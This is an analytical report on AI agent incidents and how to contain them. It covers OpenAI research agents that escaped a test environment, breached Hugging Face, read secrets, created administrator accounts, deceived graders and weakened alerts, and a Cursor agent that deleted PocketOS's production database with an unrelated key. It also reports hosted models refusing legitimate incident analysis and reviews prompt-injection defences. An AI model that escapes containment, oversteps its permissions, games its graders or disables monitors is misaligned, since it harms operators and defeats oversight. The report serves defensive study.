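Hugging Face's *Anatomy of a frontier-lab agent intrusion* (2026), an animated replay, shows a total of 17,613 recovered actions in about 6,280 groups, or just under three actions per group. The daily counts in noze's summary also add up to 17,613.

| Day | Recovered actions | Share |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 9 July | 3,779 | 21% |
| 10 July | 1,135 | 6% |
| 11 July | 7,677 | 44% |
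| 12 July | 3,892 | 22% |
| 13 July | 1,130 | 6% |

While cutting off the intrusion, Hugging Face retrieved some of the agents' logs from the outside system they had been using, and much of this record comes from those logs. Its staff matched the logs to individual commands and then compared them with Hugging Face's own platform logs. This check was necessary because the agents had full control of the outside system and could have altered anything there. The logs might also not have survived, so a company cannot rely on an intruder's logs as its audit trail. The total of 17,613 actions includes only those that Hugging Face could recover.

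Most of those actions failed, according to Fortune (2026). Adrien Carreira, who helped write Hugging Face's report, told Fortune that every destructive request the agent made to the cloud provider used a setting that simulates an action without performing it. An investigator who saw only the names of those requests would have concluded that they were attempts to wreck the system. The arguments and results of each call are therefore worth the cost of storing.

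The logs were also hard to read because the agents had encoded much of what they moved. A simple search found only a quarter of the stolen credentials that Hugging Face eventually identified. Replacing only those would have left the other three-quarters working. Replacing credentials broadly is safer whenever investigators are unsure that they have read everything. Hugging Face did this, and included some credentials for systems the agents had not entered.

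Fragments of the cybersecurity test were also scattered across Hugging Face's machines. No one intended them to mislead, but responders could not distinguish them from real hidden malware. SANS reports that Hugging Face rebuilt roughly a third of its infrastructure from clean copies. Rebuilding was probably quicker than deciding which fragments were harmless, but it requires clean copies that the agents could not have changed.

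Hugging Face concluded that, apart from records of search queries, the agents had accessed only five customer datasets, all apparently connected to the test. OpenAI reports that the agents also downloaded four of Hugging Face's private code repositories.

### The models that refused to read the logs

Reading 17,000 events by hand was impractical, so Hugging Face's responders asked leading commercial models to analyze them. The models refused because the logs were full of real attack commands, and the providers' safeguards could not distinguish someone investigating an attack from someone preparing one. ZenML and noze identify the models as Anthropic's Claude Opus and Fable.

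Hugging Face switched to GLM-5.2, a freely downloadable model from the Chinese company Z.ai, and ran it on its own machines. GLM-5.2 helped decode the hidden material, list the affected credentials and build a tool for browsing the actions. Hugging Face says the analysis took hours instead of days. Running the model in-house also kept the attack data, including working passwords, from going to another company.

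Hugging Face advises teams to have a capable model ready on their own infrastructure before an incident, but it does not regard the refusals as an argument against safeguards on hosted models. Lee goes further and argues that a provider's agreement to make exceptions is no substitute for a model the team has already tested.

That seems right for a company whose logs are likely to contain attack code. The refund company's logs are mostly emails and order records, which a hosted model would probably analyze without refusing. The company should still test this in a drill, with a sample that includes a prompt injection, and name a second model in the playbook. Whichever model reads the logs should have no tools.

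### Stopping agents when nobody knows how many there are

OpenAI's alert came at 12:03 on 19 July, and responders began stopping the test at 17:37. In those five and a half hours, agents read 956 secrets (passwords, keys and similar data) from OpenAI's cloud storage for credentials and created a new administrator account. Responders deleted the account eight hours after the agents created it.

Early on 20 July, responders shut down six containers (isolated packages of running software) that agents had created. They also disabled 311 repositories that agents had used to exchange messages and removed 22 administrator accounts that agents had made. OpenAI later prevented the test from starting, at first blocked all outbound network access for work in that research environment, and removed the shared service that the agents had repeatedly taken over. It also rebuilt the compromised machines.

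The link to Hugging Face came from files OpenAI had preserved from an outside account the agents had used. Staff found Hugging Face credentials in the files and asked Hugging Face to revoke them. Hugging Face replied that it had already replaced two of them after an intrusion into its systems. Its investigators had also found the same outside account and the address of an OpenAI server. If OpenAI had deleted the files to contain the damage, the companies would have taken longer to make this connection, or might never have made it.

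OpenAI first dealt with one test, then with what agents had left behind, then with the network, and finally with the models. Responders must find each container and account to end six containers and remove 22 accounts, and they cannot know whether they have missed any. They can deny network access without finding them all. When the number of agents is unknown, it is better to cut off whatever they all depend on first and count them afterwards, as the refund company does by closing the gateway and revoking the credentials.

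Even stopping all use of a model family requires a complete inventory. Staff reported on 23 July that all work using the main model's family had stopped, but another checkpoint of that family, which had little traffic, turned out to be still running and did not stop until 29 July. A search for unusually heavy activity would not have found it. OpenAI would have needed a register of every saved copy and every place where one could run. It has since moved the family's checkpoints into restricted storage and removed the available copies from their original locations.

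### The thirty-minute rules

OpenAI now aims to notify security and research staff within 30 minutes after a monitor flags worrying activity. The most severe alerts, such as those for a breach of a critical security boundary, page someone at any hour, and the people paged may end the experiment. If the safety, security and research teams cannot establish within another 30 minutes that the alert is false, they should pause the activity. OpenAI is also working on software that would end a test automatically if nobody answers, and on tools to stop all work of a given type across the company.

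Under the second rule, staff need a reason to let a test continue, whereas on 27 June they needed a reason to stop it. Stopping an internal test by mistake wastes computing time but leaves no customer waiting, so OpenAI can tolerate more false stops than the refund company can.

Round-the-clock paging is easy to justify because the 27 June alert came on a Saturday and the 5 July and 19 July alerts came on Sundays.

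Had the rules applied on 19 July, they would have required a pause by about 13:03, an hour after the alert and 100 minutes before agents read the 956 secrets. This assumes that staff would have classed the alert as severe and that the pause would have worked. An hour would be far too long for a fast payment fault, but it suits an intrusion that unfolds over days.

The rules also count the first 30 minutes from when a monitor detects something, not from when the agents start doing it, so the time before detection is left out. OpenAI plans to decide who may pause work, isolate systems, notify outsiders and approve a restart. The post-mortem that Lee co-wrote likewise recommends that every agent have a named human owner and that, before an incident begins, somebody already have the authority to shut it down.

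### Would the new monitoring have caught it?

OpenAI says its present monitoring would have paged the security team before the agents breached Hugging Face. In a simulation OpenAI later ran of the incident, the alert came about 30 minutes after the agents first escaped and more than 30 hours before the breach, according to The Tribune's *OpenAI expands AI safety monitoring after agents breach restricted environments*.

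The monitor would plausibly have detected something. It checks agents' written reasoning as well as their tool calls, and OpenAI found that the models were very explicit in their reasoning when they tried to deceive the test's graders. A similar monitor existed in July but was focused on staff's coding sessions instead of research runs, so poor coverage may explain much of the failure.

But OpenAI made this judgement after studying the incident and improving its ability to recognise that kind of behaviour. Almost any monitor does well on the case its designers had in mind. OpenAI's report also gives no false-alarm rate for the monitor. A fairer test would fix the monitor's settings beforehand, run it over ordinary weeks as well as the incident, and count every time it pages someone.

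A page would have helped only if it had also changed what responders did. In June, they received an alert, traced it to the right test and let the test continue. The rule that staff must pause when in doubt is probably the more valuable change, but the simulation cannot test it.

OpenAI also believes that the warning would have let responders step in well before the models could access external services. This is hard to reconcile with its own table, which shows agents running commands on the outside system about 44 hours before they obtained data from Hugging Face. A warning 30 hours before the breach would have come about 14 hours too late to protect that system. "More than 30 hours" could mean much more, since agents had reached the internet on 8 July, three days before the breach. The claim would then hold, but OpenAI would need to state which escape it counted as the first.

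### A second escape in September

A real test followed on 20 September, another Sunday, when a research model escaped from a restricted training environment through a gap in its network filtering, according to TechSpot's *OpenAI pauses training after a model escaped containment* (2026). The Tribune reports that OpenAI's monitoring flagged the escape within 15 minutes and that a person began reviewing it three minutes later. In July, eleven and a half days had passed between the agents' return to the internet and the alert that led OpenAI to stop them.

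Notification came well within the 30-minute goal, though these are OpenAI's own figures for an escape that it caught. TechSpot reports that the kill switch failed, which is a reason to test it separately from the alarm, as the refund company's drill does. Kahn (2026) points out in *OpenAI pauses training a second time after saying its AI agents escaped* that the security upgrades made after July were not enough to prevent the escape. OpenAI paused training of its most advanced models for 11 days and resumed on 1 October.

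By the end of October, the monitoring covered all internal use of OpenAI's coding agent and every reinforcement learning run and evaluation of models at least as capable as GPT-6 Astra, the company's flagship. But Ghaffary (2026) reports in *Agents turned off alerts, weakened system that flags AI misbehavior* that OpenAI's agents had weakened or disabled some of the alerts during internal coding work. Operators should therefore require a credential that no agent holds to change alert settings, as with the gateway's cap.

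## Prompts compared with limits enforced outside the model

The agents that attacked Hugging Face ran without the system prompts that OpenAI uses in its products. Better instructions mostly can't replace caps, credentials and stop switches, though, because a prompt changes how likely a bad action is but doesn't limit the damage once bad actions start, as a hard cap does.

### What a better prompt is worth

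Suppose the invented refund company's agents get 1% of their 3,600 daily refunds wrong. At $40 each, those 36 refunds cost $1,440 a day. If someone rewrites the prompt with a clearer policy and a few worked examples, and the error rate falls to 0.1%, the company saves about $1,300 a day, or $473,000 a year. The hard cap of $25,000 an hour would save none of this, because 36 wrong refunds spread over a day total far less than the cap.

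But the 0.1% is an average over the emails and pages that the agents usually read. If all fifty agents read the same misleading page, they will probably make the same mistake, since they run the same model with the same prompt. Their error rate on that page could be 0.1% or 100%, and the company cannot tell from its records, which predate the page. A lower error rate on ordinary days also does not reduce what a fast fault can cost, which is still $600,000 in thirty minutes without a cap and at most $50,000 with one.

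The cap therefore saves at least $550,000 per fast fault. If these faults happen less often than about once every fourteen months, the better prompt saves more money on average. But the company can absorb a loss of $1,440 a day indefinitely, while it might not survive losing $600,000 in one morning.

### The PocketOS deletion

PocketOS makes software that car rental companies use to manage bookings, payments and vehicles. Its founder, Jer Crane, wrote the fullest account of how the company lost its database, *An AI Agent Just Destroyed Our Production Data. It Confessed in Writing*. Live Science's *'I violated every principle I was given'* dates the deletion to Friday, 24 April 2026.

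The agent was the coding tool Cursor, running Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6. It was doing a routine job in the staging environment, a copy of the system that developers use for testing. When a credential did not match, the agent set out to fix the problem by deleting a storage volume at Railway, the company that hosted PocketOS's data. It searched for a key that would allow this and found one in a file unrelated to the task. Crane had created that key to add and remove web domains, without realising that it gave access to everything in the account.

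The agent sent Railway a single request to delete a volume, and Railway carried it out without asking for confirmation. In nine seconds, this deleted the volume, which held the production database, along with its backups. The newest backup Crane could find was three months old. On Saturday morning, customers arrived at car rental companies that had no record of them, and Crane spent the day helping to rebuild bookings from payment records, calendars and confirmation emails.

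One of the agent's written rules prohibited guessing, and another prohibited "destructive/irreversible git commands" unless the user asked for them. Git tracks versions of code, so the second rule did not literally cover deleting a storage volume. A person would understand the rule's purpose, and a model usually would too, but a rule that names one kind of destruction prevents other kinds only if the model extends it to them. When Crane asked for an explanation, the agent wrote that it had guessed the deletion would affect only staging and had violated all its principles. This is weak evidence of what went wrong, as is any account an agent gives of its own actions.

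Railway kept separate off-site copies for disasters, although early coverage, including Techzine's, reported that PocketOS could not fully recover its recent data. Railway's Abdelwahab explains in *Your AI wants to nuke your database. Guardrails fix that* that the deletion had made the backups look unavailable on the customer's screen. Leib (2026) reports in *'Rogue' AI agent from Cursor goes haywire, deletes company's entire database* that Crane announced the recovery on Sunday, and that it took 30 minutes once he was in contact with Railway's chief executive. Tom's Hardware describes the recovery as apparently complete, but PocketOS's customers had nearly two days of disruption.

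Railway confirms the broad key, the delete request and the recovery. The details of the task, the written rules and the agent's explanation come mainly from Crane's own account, and he was blaming two suppliers and had contacted lawyers. Crane wrote that every Railway key has full permissions, but Abdelwahab lists narrower ones, limited to a workspace, a project or an environment. Abdelwahab concedes that Railway's setup process made the broadest key the easiest to choose.

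| Control | What it would have changed |
| --- | --- |
| A written rule that names storage volumes | Made the deletion less likely |
| Spending cap | Nothing, because the harm did not come from spending |
| Limit on tool calls | Nothing, unless the limit on deletions was zero |
| Gateway rule against deletions | Blocked the request, if the agent could reach Railway only through the gateway |
| Key limited to staging | Blocked the request, unless staging and production shared the volume |
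| Key limited to web domains | Blocked the request |
| Approval by a person | Probably stopped it, if the request showed that the volume was in production |
| 48-hour delay before deletion | Let PocketOS undo it |
| Backups with another supplier | Let PocketOS start restoring on Friday |
| Audit trail | Shown which key the agent used, but only afterwards |

The gateway row has a condition because the agent sent the request with a general command for contacting web services, not with Railway's official tools. A rule attached to those tools would have missed it.

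Railway's narrower keys might not have helped either. Abdelwahab describes all but one type, meant for outside apps, as limiting where a key works, and mentions no limit on which operations it allows. Web domains usually belong to the live site, so a key that could change them might well have worked on the production database too.

Railway (2026) has since made deletions through its API recoverable for 48 hours, as they already were in its dashboard. This is a very good control for agents because it works regardless of the agent's reasoning and gives people two days to notice a mistake and undo it.

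Crane concludes that "system prompts are advisory, not enforcing." Crane is right that prompts can't guarantee compliance, but one failure is little evidence of how many deletions similar instructions have prevented, because people rarely report the cases where an agent followed its rules.

### How much prompts can achieve

The most striking result in favour of prompts comes from OpenAI. After the July incident, it built a test of how often a model compromises infrastructure outside its task while working on the same cybersecurity exercises. The baseline used the short, generic system prompts that OpenAI gives research models. In preliminary experiments, the rate fell to less than 1% of the baseline when the model ran with the Codex harness and system prompt, which encourages it to stay within bounds.

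OpenAI says only that the tendency "can drop" a hundredfold, and gives neither the baseline rate nor the number of runs. Elsewhere in the same report, it attributes the improvement to using ChatGPT's harness and prompt instead of Codex's.

OpenAI also changed the harness and the prompt together. The harness may restrict tools or require approval, so some of the improvement could come from limits outside the model. Testing both prompts with both harnesses would separate the effects.

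Even if the prompt caused the entire reduction, the remaining cases matter when there are many agents. Roughly 700 agents coordinated in July, so a hundredfold reduction would leave seven. A single agent gave the others the credentials of 14 Hugging Face users by posting them on the shared message board. This estimate is crude, because seven agents would also have had far fewer discoveries to share.

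Tests with published counts show smaller but still large effects. In *AgentPolicyForge*, a project at Amazon's cloud division, Shang, Du and colleagues (2026) gave Claude Sonnet 5 requests designed to make it break a company's rules, such as a limit on transfers. Putting the rules in its prompt reduced the share of these cases in which it broke them from 98.5% to 14.8%, but it also refused 8.8% of legitimate requests with the rules in place.

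Rules in a prompt work less well if the agent cannot see the facts they depend on. *Policy-Invisible Violations in LLM-Based Agents* (Wu and Gong, 2026) describes a user who asks an agent to share an onboarding folder with a new engineer. One file in the folder is for the personnel department only, but this restriction doesn't appear in anything the agent can read. Across five models and 60 cases of this kind, adding general rules to the prompt cut the violation rate from 95.3% to 40.7%. With the rules, the rate ranged from 25% for Claude Sonnet 4.6 to 85% for GPT-5.4 nano, so a company that switches to a cheaper model may lose much of the protection even if its prompt stays the same.

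### Written and enforced rules on the same tasks

The cleanest comparisons keep the written rules in the prompt and add software that enforces them. Two groups of researchers did this with the airline tasks in τ²-bench, a public test in which an agent handles customers' requests under a written policy. The airline's tools will carry out many requests that the policy forbids. For example, the cancellation tool may check that a booking exists but not whether the fare allows cancellation.

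*NOMOS* (Yu, Kim and Choi, 2026) turns the policy into fixed rules that check each tool call against the customer's messages and earlier tool results, ignoring the agent's own claims. In tests with an open model of 26 billion parameters, 234 of the agent's 353 changes to bookings broke a rule without this gate (66.3%), compared with 3 of 116 with it (2.6%). The number of changes that followed the rules fell only slightly, from 119 to 113. In τ²-bench's retail tasks, the violation rate fell from 30.8% to 6.9%. Task success improved or stayed about the same in both the booking and retail tasks.

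The 66.3% figure depends partly on a strict reading of one rule. If a customer can approve several changes with a single "yes", the rate without the gate is 36.8%. The scoring also favours the gate somewhat, because it counts violations of the same policy that the gate enforces.

Reddy, Challaram and Basu (2026), in *Reason Less, Verify More*, measured whether the agent got the final result right. They wrote four checks by hand, such as whether a booking qualified for cancellation. With these checks enforced, GPT-4o mini's success rate rose from 29.6% to 42.0%, and a second set of runs with three times as many trials gave almost the same improvement. Enforcement raised success because a forbidden change usually ruins the task, and blocking it gives the agent a chance to do something else. More than half the tasks still failed because blocking a wrong action doesn't give the agent the right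 one.

GPT-4o mini is an old, small model, and stronger models need less help. But with GPT-5.2, the checks still blocked something in 43 of 250 runs, and the success rate rose from 61.2% to 71.6%. Reddy and colleagues did not repeat that test, and they treat the result as suggestive. They also found little benefit in retail, where many of the tools already enforce the rules.

Enforcement can also rely on a second model. Shang and colleagues trained a small model to check each proposed call against the written policy. Compared with the prompt alone, this reduced violations from 14.8% to 8.2% and wrongful refusals from 8.8% to 7.5%. An untrained guard based on GPT-6-luna did worse than the prompt on both measures. A second model is useful when a rule can't be written as code, but like a prompt, it only makes a bad action less likely.

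Wu and Gong's enforcement software classified 93% of actions correctly, but it had access to hidden facts that the prompted agents lacked, such as which files were for the personnel department. Their comparison therefore mixes the benefit of enforcement with the benefit of better information, although a gateway can often look up facts that an operator would not want to put in every prompt. They ran the software on finished records, so the test does not show how the agents would have responded to a refusal.

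### When an attacker writes some of the text

In *Progent* (Shi, He and colleagues, 2025), a model reads the user's request and lists the tool calls it needs, and ordinary code enforces the list. If the model later tries to allow more calls, the software detects the expansion and requests approval. On AgentDojo's prompt injection tests, attacks succeeded 39.9% of the time with no defence and 1.0% with Progent. In another set of tests, Progent reduced the attack success rate from 70.3% to 3.9%, while defences based purely on prompts, such as telling the agent to disregard commands in the material it reads, did little.

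Shi and colleagues report that Progent causes almost no loss of useful work, but Yu and colleagues got a less favourable result when they ran it on AgentDojo's banking tasks with their own open model. The attack success rate fell from 46.5% to 5.6%, and success on ordinary tasks fell from 79.2% to 62.5%. With Yu and colleagues' own gate, every attack failed and the agent completed 70.8% of ordinary tasks. However, they were testing a competitor's system. There were also only 16 ordinary tasks, so the difference between the two systems could be due to chance.

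Progent's failures are more informative than its score. Most of the successful attacks occurred in response to two user requests to pay a bill. The user had not named the recipient's account, so the generated rules could not specify it and allowed payments to the attacker's account. Yu and colleagues' rule allowed payments only to accounts that the user had named or previously paid. It also blocked payment of a genuine bill, because the account number appeared only in the bill itself, where an attacker would put a false one.

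*AgentSpec* (2025) tested enforced rules on an agent that controls a robot. Without the rules, the agent carried out up to 79% of the dangerous instructions, depending on the type of hazard. With them, it carried out none, and its success rate on safe tasks fell from 58.6% to 54.3%. The researchers wrote the rules from descriptions of the risks in the test and did not try putting the same rules in the prompt. This shows that enforcement can work on known hazards, but not how much better it works than instructions.

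| Test | Comparison | Harm | Legitimate work |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Yu and colleagues, airline | Prompt, then prompt and gate | 66.3% to 2.6% of changes | Success improved or stayed about the same |
| Reddy and colleagues, airline | Prompt, then prompt and gate | No overall rate | 29.6% to 42.0% of tasks succeeded |
| Shang and colleagues, company rules | Prompt, then a trained guard model | 14.8% to 8.2% of harmful requests | 8.8% to 7.5% of good requests refused |
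| Shi and colleagues, AgentDojo | No defence, then enforced rules | 39.9% to 1.0% of attacks | Almost unchanged |
| Yu and colleagues' rerun of Progent, banking | No defence, then enforced rules | 46.5% to 5.6% of attacks | 79.2% to 62.5% of tasks succeeded |
| *AgentSpec*, robot control | No defence, then enforced rules | Up to 79%, then 0%, of dangerous instructions | 58.6% to 54.3% of tasks succeeded |

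These percentages count different things, so they cannot be used to rank the systems. All the enforced rules except Shang and colleagues' guard run as fixed code, but none of these tests checks whether total loss stays under a limit. In the fast fault, with 500 bad refunds a minute, a rule that blocks 97% of them would still let through 15 a minute, worth $600, so the company would still need its cap.

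### Telling an agent what it has left

Operators can also put a budget in the prompt, hoping the agent will plan around it. Stating the number alone may not change the agent's behavior much. In *Budget-Aware Tool Use Enables Effective Agent Scaling* (2025), a standard agent running Gemini 2.5 Pro made an average of 13.77 searches with a budget of 30 tool calls and 14.24 with a budget of 100. Its accuracy barely changed either. The agent stopped once it found a plausible answer, even with most of the larger budget unused.

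Agents that kept track of their remaining budget did better, mainly because they chose their tool calls more carefully. This improvement in quality is a good reason to show an agent its budget, but an agent that uses its budget well on average can still exceed it, as most models did in *To Call or Not to Call*.

*BAGEN* (Lin, Wang and colleagues, 2026) tested whether agents can predict how much more of their budget they will need to finish a job. At each step, the agent had to give a lower and an upper estimate, and raise an alert if it was unlikely to finish. Across five leading agents and four environments, agents that were better at the tasks were only slightly better at predicting their budget needs. The correlation was about 0.35, so task ability accounted for roughly an eighth of the variation in budget awareness. The study also found that training can improve this awareness.

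The refund company could use such estimates to reduce half-finished work. If an agent has five tool calls left and estimates that it will need eight, it can hand the case to a person before it starts a refund. The harness should still enforce its own limit, because the agent's estimate may be wrong.

### Objections to limits outside the model

A fixed rule cannot judge whether a customer's story about a broken kettle is believable, and Reddy and colleagues limit their claims to policies that software can check against the current state of the system. Such rules can still take an action's context into account. *Formal Policy Enforcement for Agentic Systems* (Palumbo, Choudhary and colleagues, 2026) describes software that records which earlier messages and files may have influenced each action. It can allow an email based on a public document and block the same kind of email if it draws on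 both a secret file and text from an outsider.

When a decision does need judgement, the operator can let the model make it and cap the total loss from its mistakes. The refund company might let its agents offer goodwill refunds of up to $40 per customer, with a total of $500 a day. The model decides who deserves one, and even if it decides badly every time, the company loses at most $500 a day.

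Limits enforced outside the model also block legitimate work, and badly written ones can block nearly all of it. Yu and colleagues had a model turn policies into rules, and "authenticate the user before any action" became a rule that blocked every tool, including the two that authenticate users. During development, another rule blocked 95.9% of the calls it checked in runs that had completed their task. When one of Reddy and colleagues' four checks blocked something, it was right only 5% of the time.

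Prompts can also lead a model to refuse good requests, as Claude Sonnet 5 did with 8.8% of them. An operator can find a bad rule more easily than a recurring error in a model's behavior. Yu and colleagues test their rules on old transcripts to find any rules that would have blocked successful work. The refund company could do the same with last month's refunds before enforcing a new rule. If the finished rule wrongly refused 1% of refunds, staff would have 36 extra cases a day, or 72 minutes of work.

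People get used to approving requests, as Anthropic's paid testers did. An operator can ask for approval less often and limit the harm from careless approvals. In Shi and colleagues' AgentDojo tests, only 6% of changes to the rules needed approval. The attack rate was 1.0% when every such request was approved automatically and zero with human review. The difference was small because the rules were already narrow. A 48-hour delay helps even after someone carelessly approves a deletion as large as the one at PocketOS.

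The hardest objection to answer is that a capable agent may find a path nobody thought to guard. The PocketOS agent found a key in an unrelated file, and OpenAI's agents found new faults in supporting software. Enforcement also misses violations in routine coding work. *ActPlane* (2026) compared several kinds of enforcement on 190 recorded runs. A model that judged each call, a set of text patterns and a system that tracked information between tools each detected only 34–40% of violations. Enforcement in the operating system detected 77.2% but still missed more than a fifth.

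The best reply is to put the limit where the harm would happen. An agent can find many routes to the refund company's payment service, but they all draw on the same prepaid balance of $25,000, so it cannot pay out more than that. Deletions and disclosures seldom have a single point where a limit can be enforced, so operators need several independent controls. OpenAI's report likewise advises against assuming that any single control is fully robust. Good instructions also help, because an agent that rarely looks for a way around a control is less likely to find one.

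### Which rules belong where

A rule belongs in the prompt if following it takes judgement, or if knowing it helps the agent plan. It needs enforcement outside the model if breaking it once, or a thousand times in a row, would do more harm than the operator can accept. Many rules belong in both places. The table applies these tests to the refund company and to a coding agent like the one at PocketOS.

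| Rule | Place | How to apply it |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Be polite and answer the customer's actual question | Prompt | Staff review a sample of replies |
| Ask a person when the policy is unclear | Prompt | The agent needs a tool for handing over the case |
| Judge whether a damage claim is believable | Both | The model decides, within limits per customer and per day |
| Issue no refund above $200, and only one per order | Both | The prompt saves pointless attempts, and the gateway refuses them |
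| Pay refunds only to the original card | Enforced limit | The gateway takes the card from the order record |
| Pay out no more than $25,000 an hour in total | Enforced limit | The gateway reserves each refund before sending it |
| Finish the case before the tool calls run out | Both | The prompt shows how many are left, and the harness reserves the last three |
| Ignore instructions in customers' emails | Both | The prompt makes obedience less likely, and narrow permissions limit the harm |
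| Do not reveal other customers' details | Both | The gateway removes fields that the agent does not need |
| Stay inside the staging environment | Both | The prompt explains the boundary, and the network and credentials enforce it |
| Do not delete production data | Both | The agent's key does not allow it, and the service delays every deletion |
| Stop when a person says so | Enforced limit | The gateway refuses new actions, and staff revoke the credentials |
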